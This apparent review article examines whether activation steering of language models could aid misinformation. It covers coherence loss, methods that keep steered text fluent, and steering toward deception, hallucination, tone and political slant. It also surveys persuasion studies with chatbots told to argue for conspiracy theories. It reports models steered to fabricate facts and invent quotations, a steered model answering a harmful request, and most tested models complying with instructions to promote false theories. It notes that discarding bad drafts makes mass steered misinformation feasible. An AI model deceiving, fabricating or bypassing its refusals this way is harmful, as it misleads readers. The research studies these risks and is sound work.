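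These averages cover all trials. Bas and Novak tried strengths across a twentyfold range, and coherence approached zero at the highest. Most behaviours were expressed most strongly at low or moderate strengths, so nobody would have a reason to use the strongest settings. If the averages include those settings, a careful operator could do considerably better than 49.3. Vectors made from more examples also allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

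How well steering worked depended on the kind of behaviour. The table gives average scores for expressing the intended trait.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as a pirate or an athlete | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

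Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A convincing false article needs both, because it has to surround the false detail with many accurate ones.

Hallucination, or fabricating information, was among the behaviours that steering strengthened most. It scored over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. This is evidence that someone can deliberately make a model fabricate more, but because Bas and Novak steered towards hallucination on purpose, it doesn't show that steering towards another trait would increase fabrication by as much. They also warn that an LLM judge may score exaggerated answers too highly.

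Model size may explain part of the damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports results for two Llama models steered with internal features. Coherence scores fell by about half in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 4.62 to 2.24, but by only about a fifth in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 4.94 to 3.89. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% in the smaller model and from 87% to 73% in the larger one.

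### Changes that perplexity misses

A single coherence score doesn't show what has gone wrong in a text. Adarsh and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen looked for specific changes in how steered models explain and argue. They had an LLM judge compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and name the differences, which gave 1,028 candidates. They reduced these by hand to 26 dimensions and kept the 15 on which the judge agreed reasonably well with a human annotator.

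The study tested each of 15 dimensions on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and 11 sets of questions, for a total of 495 tests. Steering shifted the dimension by a statistically significant amount in 424 tests (86%). With hundreds of questions in every set, even a small shift can be significant, so the direction and consistency of the shifts are more informative than the count. Contradiction increased in 91% of its tests and ambiguity in 94%, both with large effect sizes. Repetition increased in 61%. Steered answers contained less evidence for their claims in 49% of tests and more in 33%.

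The vectors in this study targeted traits such as short-sightedness and wealth seeking, which have nothing to do with contradiction, so the changes were side effects. Perplexity barely tracked these changes, and its correlation with any of the 15 dimensions never exceeded 0.38.

The definition of perplexity helps to explain why. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

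Suppose a closure notice has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, which gives it a perplexity of 4. If the reopening day is changed so that it contradicts an earlier sentence, and that token's probability falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 4.13, although readers can no longer tell which day is correct. Repetition can even lower perplexity, since a word that has already appeared ten times in a row is easy to predict.

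Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a similar gap when they gave two models personas such as "evil" or "humorous". Coherence collapsed at steering strengths that barely changed scores on the MMLU academic exam, and perplexity did not reliably reveal the collapse. Much of the earlier work on steering checked only these two measures, so it could have missed serious damage.

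Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified an extreme persona than when they steered the model back towards neutral behaviour. This is further evidence against the symmetry argument, since there may be less room to steer in the reverse direction before the text becomes incoherent.

### Keeping activations in the familiar range

If text breaks because activations leave the familiar range, an obvious remedy is to stop at its edge. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this separately for every token. They record activations from prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour, and then choose

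the largest α such that d(P(h + αv)) ≤ ε

Here P compresses the activation to the few directions in which the recorded activations vary most. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a point is from the average of the recorded activations, relative to their spread in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the recorded activations lie.

Suppose activations have one dimension, the target activations average 10, and 95% of them lie between 6 and 14. If v adds 4 at α = 1, the method uses α = 3 for an activation of 2 and α = 1 for an activation of 10. Both end at 14, the far edge of the range. With more dimensions, the line along v may miss the target region, and the method then uses the closest point on the line.

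Vogels and colleagues compared the method with contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and with MERA, which sets its strength using a linear probe. The steering score is the share of answers initially lacking the target behaviour that steering corrects. For example, steering that raises the share of answers showing the behaviour from 40% to 70% corrects half of the remaining 60% and scores 0.5. The table shows averages over six models and three open-ended tests.

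| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength, lower | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength, higher | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering had much more effect than either fixed strength, with slightly higher perplexity. MERA collapsed on some tests. Perplexity was the only measure of text quality, and it does not detect contradictions or most other discourse changes. The compression keeps only 40% of the variation in the activations, so an activation can pass the check and still be unusual in the directions that P leaves out.

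### Steering fewer tokens, or fewer parts of the model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave most tokens alone. They instructed a model to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. One of their methods takes the reading ρ of each token along the steering direction u, a vector of length one, and acts only if ρ is below a threshold m:

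h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards honesty left coherence at about 87 to 89 out of 100. Uniform steering did as well as the selective methods on single answers, but it produced the most repetition over conversations of five to ten turns. In the compassion test, its coherence also declined from turn to turn, while coherence under the selective methods stayed steady.

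Herbster and colleagues provide the best evidence that steered text can stay coherent, but they chose settings that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence. Their high scores therefore show that such settings exist, not that they are common. They also steered towards the model's usual good behaviour, which Izawa and colleagues' evidence suggests is the easier direction.

Other fixes limit where the edit acts. Izawa and colleagues steered only three attention heads that carry style and persona, which gave similar control with much less loss of coherence. Luo and colleagues removed the part of the vector that draws attention away from important tokens. This cut the performance loss on reasoning and other tasks by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. FLAS, the flow-based method, also kept text fluent at high strengths in its larger model. Most of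 these results come from English prompts, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that side effects tend to grow in other languages even where the intended effect remains.

### Adding a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues try to undo the damage instead of preventing it. They build a vector for the affected dimension, such as formality, from answers in which it is strong and answers in which it is absent. They then add or subtract this vector alongside the original one:

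h′ = h + αv ± k|α|w

Here v is the vector for the intended behaviour, w is the vector for the dimension, and k sets the strength of the correction. The correction is proportional to |α|, so it is zero when there is no steering.

The correction returned the dimension to its unsteered score in 78% of cases. It succeeded more often when removing something that steering had introduced (83%) than when restoring something that steering had removed (74%). The gap was much larger for depth of reasoning (96% against 63%). The intended behaviour survived in about 93% of cases, meaning that the model still preferred the same one of two short answers.

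These figures somewhat overstate how well the correction works. Adarsh and colleagues raised k step by step for each answer until the correction worked, which requires someone to know what is wrong with the answer and when it is fixed. Of the 484 successful corrections they read, only 74% were free of defects, and 16% were repetitive. If that sample is typical, about 58% of attempts (0.78 × 0.74) gave a corrected text without defects. Repetition was also the hardest problem to correct, with a success rate of 48%. They did not try to correct the loss of evidence or the two changes that steering caused most consistently, contradiction and ambiguity.

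### When better steering removes a limit on misuse

Incoherence limits both honest and dishonest uses of steering. A company cannot deploy a safety vector that makes its model ramble, and a propagandist gains little from an article that contradicts itself. Researchers have good reasons to fix this, but their fixes do not depend on the vector's purpose. In their own demonstration, Vogels and colleagues steered a small Gemma model to answer a harmful request. With MERA, the model produced fragments of the same few words, while with In-Distribution Steering it produced a readable answer. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could add evidence and depth of reasoning to a text or remove them.

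Incoherence is a weak limit on steered misinformation, because a deceiver can discard bad drafts. If only half of all drafts are coherent and drafts fail independently, the chance of at least one coherent draft in five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. A person or another language model can do the sorting. Wei and colleagues automated it with a classifier that rejected degenerate candidates, and with the longest context this cut the number of degenerate passages to between a third and a half. It also weakened control, lowering the correlation between the text's storminess and its target from 0.96 to 0.79. Incoherence therefore adds drafting and sorting work but doesn't prevent steered misinformation. The extra work matters most to someone who wants thousands of articles with no human check.

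### What the tests miss about long articles

None of these studies measured the consistency of long, factual-sounding articles written by a steered model. Braun and colleagues capped their summaries at 50 to 300 tokens. Wei and colleagues generated very long texts, but these were sea fiction, in which statements don't need to be true. The other studies used answers to questions or turns in a conversation.

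Coherence scores from LLM judges are hard to compare across studies because the definitions differ. Herbster and colleagues defined coherence as fluency, structure and grammar, Bas and Novak included logical consistency, and Izawa and colleagues also required the absence of hallucination. Text that scores 88 in one study may therefore be worse than text that scores 80 in another. A judge given only the article also cannot verify a plausible figure, and grading fluency does not require checking whether dates in different paragraphs agree. An article that keeps its invented names, dates and figures consistent for a thousand words could get the same score as one that changes them halfway through.

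## Can steering change a text's truthfulness, tone and slant?

Coherent text helps a deceiver only if steering can also change the properties deception depends on. Testing this second premise requires separate tests for what a text claims, how it sounds, and what the model represents as true. For example, a model could rewrite the library's notice in a warmer tone and keep the closing day. It could also give the wrong day, either because its activations represent the wrong day or because something makes it write a different day from the one they represent.

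### Truthfulness in multiple-choice tests

Much of the interest in steering for truthfulness began with inference-time intervention, which in 2023 improved scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions often answered with common misconceptions. Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on the multiple-choice version, which is scored in two ways.

MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the true option a higher probability than any false one. MC2 is the total probability of the true options divided by the total for all options.

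| Model and method | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 21.1 | 32.8 | – |
| Inference-time intervention | 24.5 | 37.1 | −1.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1 | 38.7 | −1.3 |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0 | 40.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 25.5 | 40.3 | – |
| Inference-time intervention | 30.1 | 45.4 | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 32.9 | 48.2 | −0.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 33.2 | 48.7 | −0.6 |

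Linear-AcT did best on both models, though on Llama3-8B its lead over a plain mean shift was within the variation between runs. Even with Linear-AcT, Llama3-8B preferred a false option on two thirds of the questions.

These gains are weak evidence about free text. Suppose a model gives a question's one true option a probability of 0.02 and its two false options 0.03 and 0.01. The model fails on MC1, and its MC2 score is 0.02/0.06, or 33%. If steering raises the true option to 0.04, the model passes MC1 and its MC2 score rises to 50%. But the three options together have a probability of only 0.08, so the model would write something else 92% of the time, and neither score covers those answers. Likewise, if a reversed map lowered MC1, that would show that the model now prefers the listed misconceptions, but not that it would write a false article.

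### Honesty and accuracy

A model can write something false even when it can produce the correct answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) studied this with MASK, a benchmark that asks about each fact twice. The first prompt is neutral, and the benchmark treats the model's answer as its belief. The second prompt pressures the model to contradict that belief. MASK counts the second answer as honest if it agrees with the belief, even if the belief is wrong.

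Góral and colleagues spread the steering over many layers in a bell curve:

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

μ is the layer where steering is strongest, and σ sets the width of the curve. A layer at a distance σ from the centre gets 61% of the peak strength, and one at twice that distance gets 14%. Steering with this curve raised the honesty score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0 out of 100.

Steering a single layer was less dependable than the bell curve. In Mistral 7B it raised honesty from 18.9 to 40.7, more than the bell curve did (32.9). But in two Qwen models it lowered honesty, from 27.0 to 24.4 and from 23.4 to 20.9, while the bell curve raised it to 33.9 and 30.1. So a developer who steers for honesty without checking the result could make a model less honest.

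None of these gains required new knowledge, because the model could already give the honest answer under a neutral prompt. But the benchmark's measure of beliefs is based on text, so it is only indirect evidence of what the activations represent.

### Directions for deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 70B both towards and away from deception. Each prompt gave the model a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, and others only created an incentive to deceive. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication, which replaces the fact with something false, and for omission, which leaves it out. Omission matters here because a text can mislead without stating anything false.

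Luikham made difference-of-means directions from both kinds of prompt. The table shows deception scores on prompts that only gave an incentive.

| Type of deception and source of the direction | Unsteered | Towards honesty | Towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, instructed | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Fabrication, uninstructed | 6.2 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission, instructed | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
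| Omission, uninstructed | 49.7 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

Steering along the instructed direction raised fabrication from 0 to 78 even when the model was explicitly told to be honest. This is good evidence that steering can make a model write falsehoods. Steering of equal strength worked in both directions, which supports the symmetry argument. Stronger steering greatly increased perplexity and made the answers less coherent.

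However, the prompt supplied both the scenario and the fact. A high fabrication score means that the answer departed from that fact, but not that Luikham could choose the falsehood or that a reader who didn't know the fact would accept it. Some of the effect may also come from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the direction. On a small set of fabricated answers, steering towards honesty made 97% honest with the instructed direction and 86% with the uninstructed one, but random vectors of the same length also made 35% honest.

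Luikham also found that detecting deception and steering it worked best in different places. A classifier using activations from the answers recognised uninstructed deception with 93% accuracy, but accuracy was only 53%, barely better than guessing, at the token position that gave the best steering vectors. Like the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found, this result shows that a good lie detector does not necessarily provide a good way to produce or prevent lies.

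### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports much weaker results from steering. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Linear classifiers could tell the versions apart almost perfectly from their activations, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example from one version above a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

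In a control experiment, classifiers distinguished two versions fine-tuned on random data, which did not differ in honesty, about as well as they distinguished versions that did. The directions separating each pair were almost unrelated, but the near-perfect AUC for honesty may still partly reflect fine-tuning itself.

Zolfaghari then added the dishonesty direction to the honest versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 80%. Subtracting the direction also raised the share to 78%, while subtracting twice as much gave 55%. The other models showed smaller changes, also without a steady trend. Each figure comes from only 60 answers, so its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. Many of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected consisted of repeated words, which the automatic scoring could not assess properly.

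Different settings may explain why Luikham's steering worked and Zolfaghari's didn't. In four of the five models, Zolfaghari steered at one of the first three layers, where the classifier first reached its best score, although steering usually works better in later layers. Even the weakest steering added a vector as large as a typical activation at that layer. Luikham's model was also far larger, and larger models tend to tolerate steering better.

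### Vectors for making things up

Hallucination differs from deception because the model may not have the correct answer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for making a steering vector from the definition of a trait. The main examples are evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the researchers also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. InfoQ (2025) quotes them as saying that, with the hallucination vector, the model "starts to make up information". Bas and Novak also found that hallucination was among the traits that steering strengthened most.

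Anthropic developed the vectors to monitor and control changes in a model's character, and subtracting a hallucination vector is an obvious use. Like FLAS, the method needs only a description of the trait, which makes it convenient for harmful uses too.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) similarly steered a model towards hallucination. Asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes, the model produced a made-up calculation of the percentage of fires that do. The false idea came from the question, and steering made the model elaborate on it instead of rejecting it.

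### Sentiment, tone and audience

Steering is better at changing a text's tone. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that, in a range of models, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. Beaglehole and colleagues showed that steering along such a direction can also produce the degrees in between.

They trained a predictor f to estimate the star rating of Amazon appliance reviews from a model's activations x, and then computed

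M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which changing the activation raises the predicted rating fastest. The researchers used the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall, as the steering vector. When two models reviewed 100 items, changing the steering strength moved the average rating smoothly from very low to very high. The published example reviews were detailed and specific to the item. Such control could help someone who wants fake reviews, since a mildly positive review may look less suspicious than unqualified praise.

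Sentiment is only part of how a text sounds. Du and colleagues wrote up 221 everyday events with good and bad outcomes, in four tones and for four audiences. They found a shared sentiment direction, but it typically accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference vector between a text's good and bad versions. Removing it therefore leaves 84–91% of the vector's length. Some of what remains depends on tone and audience.

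To change the tone without changing the sentiment, Du and colleagues removed the overlap between the tone vector A and the sentiment direction B, which has length one:

a = A − (A · B)B

If A is (3, 4) and B is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which leaves the reading along B unchanged. With such vectors, a blind LLM judge found the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons with control sentences, and a second judge did so in 93.6%. The good or bad outcome stayed the same in 98.7% of the steered sentences.

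A smaller test steered text written for specialists towards an audience of children. The judge preferred the steered version to the unsteered one in 18 of 20 cases, though 5 of the 20 steered texts had surface flaws. In the main test, the prompt asked for one sentence and supplied the event and its outcome, so the vector only had to change the wording.

### Emotion and personality

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered four models towards emotions such as joy and anger, and towards personality traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the better settings produced the intended emotion in 74.5% of open-ended texts, with coherence at 3.9 out of 5, down from 4.7 without steering. A stronger setting produced the emotion in 92.4% of texts, but coherence fell to 1.7. Adjusting the vector's strength gave smooth control over the emotion's intensity, while using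 words such as "slightly" in a prompt did not.

The side effects matter more for misinformation. Steering toward either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct false information in a user's question. For example, if someone asks which bus goes to the library's new building when the library has not moved, the model may invent a route instead of correcting the mistake.

Joy also made the model more willing to answer requests it would normally refuse, and this happened with both prompts and vectors. A company that wants a cheerful assistant has little reason to expect either problem. Anger, however, made the model somewhat better at protecting private information.

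### Political slant

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three models with 7 billion parameters. They prompted each model to write as each of 552 US politicians and recorded the activations of its attention heads. They then trained linear probes to predict each politician's score on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), which political scientists calculate from voting records.

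Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on models' attention heads, using only politicians as examples. In each model, the probe on the best single head ranked politicians left out of training by slant with a correlation of about 0.85. Nonlinear probes did no better overall, which supports the view that the models represent slant linearly. The linear probes could also rank news outlets by slant, with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama 2. Shifting the activations of these heads made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative.

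In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A trained classifier separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for a plain difference of means. Tam then steered the model's answers to 150 prompts on contested issues.

Tam reports that steering reversed the model's position on some questions and changed its style of argument on others. It also led the model to attribute invented statements to real people, usually ones whose politics suited the chosen side. In one case, the model made up a quotation from a Republican congressman that included a specific figure for a tax increase. Such details could make a false text look well sourced.

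The published examples are limited evidence for these reversals, which Tam calls reliable without reporting how often they occurred. In the five political examples, steering left and right gave clearly opposite conclusions on two policies. Both versions opposed repealing Obamacare, and on expanding the Supreme Court, the version steered to the right attacked a Republican president. The examples also don't include the unsteered model's answers. One invented byline appeared when Tam had removed the partisan direction, so steering may not have caused all of the fabrication.

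A text can also be slanted without containing a false statement. When Tam asked where in the US to move, steering the model left produced suggestions such as Portland and Seattle, while steering it right produced Oklahoma City and Omaha. Steering had no such effect on answers about cars and home energy.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple intervention can shift models' political answers in several languages. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) warns that a single political axis can mix separate concepts, so a vector for economic policy might also change what the model writes about religion or immigration.

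Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam tested whether the steered text changed anyone's mind. A strongly partisan text may please people who already agree with it and put off everyone else.

### Where the false details come from

Steering can change a model's tone, political slant and readiness to fabricate, but it is much worse at supplying particular facts, as Bas and Novak also concluded. In the experiments by Luikham and by Du and colleagues, the prompt provided the facts. In Tam's, the model drew on what it had learned about which side public figures belong to.

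Beaglehole and colleagues asked a model about the American football player Cam Newton while steering it towards the physicist Isaac Newton. The model wrote a fluent biography of Cam Newton using specific details that were mostly true of the physicist, including his career and most famous book. When they steered in the opposite direction with less precise vectors, the model described Newton as a champion basketball player or the inventor of baseball.

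Steering can therefore redirect knowledge that a model already has, but the model has no knowledge of an event that a deceiver invents. To produce a false story about last week's council meeting, someone would have to put the names, dates and decisions in the prompt or accept whatever the model made up. Steering could then adjust the story's tone or slant.

Controlling several properties at once may be easier than Subbiah and colleagues' results suggest. Beaglehole and colleagues combined dishonesty with Shakespearean or poetic language by adding the vectors at every layer, but they showed this only through examples.

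## Do readers believe false text more when it is better written?

People come to believe false claims after a chatbot argues for those claims, but the amount of argument seems to matter more than the quality of the prose. No published experiment appears to have tested whether activation steering makes a false text more believable, so the evidence for the third premise of the misinformation argument is indirect and comes mostly from studies of chatbots that researchers instructed to persuade.

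These experiments measure four different outcomes. Someone who reads the false notice about the library may find the writing credible, believe that the library is closed on Monday, think worse of the council that runs it, or stay at home that day. Each can happen without the others. A reader might find the notice clear and official-looking but know from a friend that the library is open, or believe the notice and still go there to use the book drop.

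### What people made of steered text

The closest experiment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector that made Llama 3.1 70B warmer and more eager to build a relationship, partly by having it claim feelings and experiences of its own. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks.

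On 100-point scales, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. After the month, those who had used a warm version believed 4.9 points more strongly that AI systems really are conscious. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

So steered text can change a belief, but this was a general belief about AI, and the change took weeks of conversation. Some of the gap between the warm and cold versions may also come from the cold ones making AI seem less conscious. Participants liked moderate warmth best. They liked the warmest version less, although an earlier check with 297 people had found no loss of coherence at that strength, so strong steering can put people off even when the text is still coherent.

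Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate short texts from a Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived fear rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at the highest strength, and disgust from 0.75 to 4.86. Joy, anger and sadness rose less, and surprise hardly changed. The texts stayed easy to understand up to a little under half the maximum strength, then became harder to understand. Readers also noticed emotions that the steering had not targeted. Texts steered towards anger, for example, also seemed sadder and more disgusted.

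Participants in this study rated the emotion in the text, not what they felt or whether they believed it. Other human ratings of steered text have the same limit. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, people scored the fluency of 296 answers from 0 to 2 and gave 77% of them full marks. Their scores averaged 0.33 points higher than an LLM judge's, partly because they overlooked sentences that broke off. The five raters in the study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, all co-authors of the paper, also saw smaller differences between steering methods than the LLM judge did. Readers may therefore forgive some of the damage that LLM judges detect, which would slightly help someone trying to deceive them.

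### Fluency, repetition and trust

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to process, for example because the print is clear or the wording is simple. One explanation is that familiar statements are easy to process and, in everyday life, are more often true than unfamiliar ones, so people use ease as a rough cue for truth.

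The best-known case is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. This can happen even when they know enough to reject it. But the effect is usually modest, and much of the evidence comes from short trivia statements, which give people little else to judge by. A long article or conversation also contains arguments they can weigh.

Steering can do little to improve fluency, because chat models already write clear prose and strong steering tends to make it worse. The effect of repetition depends mainly on how often people see a claim, which a steering vector doesn't control. A deceiver could use steering to write many versions of one claim in different tones, but would still have to get the same readers to see them.

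Readers also judge a claim by source cues, such as the name of a newspaper or a person's job title, and by what they already believe. Steering can affect source cues if it makes the model invent a quotation or a byline, as Tam's partisan vectors seemed to do. It cannot change what readers believed beforehand, so even a perfectly written notice about a library on the Moon would not convince them.

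### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

The most direct evidence about false beliefs comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how strongly they believed it, and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

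The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Standard GPT-4o, also allowed to lie, had a similar effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, the truth had no advantage, although very large changes were more common in its favour. With the first chatbot, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory and 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

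Participants also found the false side more credible. They judged the two chatbots about equally unbiased, but rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found half plausible, so a chatbot that argued against a theory was also questioning their judgement.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust (a measure of how much trust varied between people). Frequent AI users shifted less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

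The fourth experiment compared four newer models and asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The table shows the results when Costello and colleagues told each model to argue for the theory. The last column gives the change in the share of participants who said they would probably publish a post supporting the theory.

| Model | Claims rated false (%) | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in support (points) |
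|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6 | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models changed beliefs by a lot, but none produced a statistically significant rise in the share of people willing to post in support. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the share willing to post against the theory by 5.5 percentage points. When the models argued against the theories, the share willing to post in support fell by 23.9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. The posts were never published, so these results measure only people's intentions to post.

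### Does lying help?

Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims of the three models that complied, and was also the most persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, but other results show that an argument for a false conclusion can use mostly true statements. Belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbot could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them.

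GPT-4o was still more persuasive when it was free to lie. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, its average effect in favour of the conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model was no more persuasive in political arguments when told to use made-up information than when told to use facts. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result may also depend on the subject. False conspiracy theories have few true facts in their favour, unlike most political positions, so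 invented evidence could add more to arguments for them.

### Why chatbots persuade

The experiment with the Llama model was part of a much larger project, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so the project measured changes in attitude, not belief in a particular fact. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

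The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average.

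The number of checkable claims predicted most of these differences. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence instruction, but fewer than 10 otherwise. If the relationship is causal, 15 more claims would add about 4.5 points (15 × 0.3).

When that version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, strategy and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate compared with 16% on average. Similarly, steered summaries begin to include invented facts while they still read well. In the persuasion experiments, though, the cause was an instruction or extra training, and the inaccuracies seem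 to have been a by-product of making more claims.

A second project gives stronger evidence that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

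The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. This makes warmth an unlikely explanation for the AI's lead, but the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of claims, because limiting length and speed changes other things too.

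Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Articles have less effect than conversations

Most misinformation reaches people as posts and articles, which don't change in response to a reader's objections. In the 2025 project, two extra groups of participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. The reported gaps imply that the messages alone still moved attitudes by about 7 points.

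*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites similar evidence from an older experiment. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues found that 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of people who had not read any. GPT-3, from 2020, wrote far less fluently than current models, so a text evidently doesn't need to match their fluency to change minds. But because the comparison group read no propaganda, the result does not show how much the quality of the writing contributed.

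Jose and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other newer models to write propaganda, and the models used loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. The researchers counted these techniques with automatic detectors checked against experts. No readers took part, so the study cannot show whether the techniques work.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of writing quality, which would require changing only the prose while keeping the false claim and its supporting evidence the same. The more persuasive texts usually also contained more argument, and an instruction to provide evidence changes a text's content as well as its style.

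### Lasting attitudes and actions

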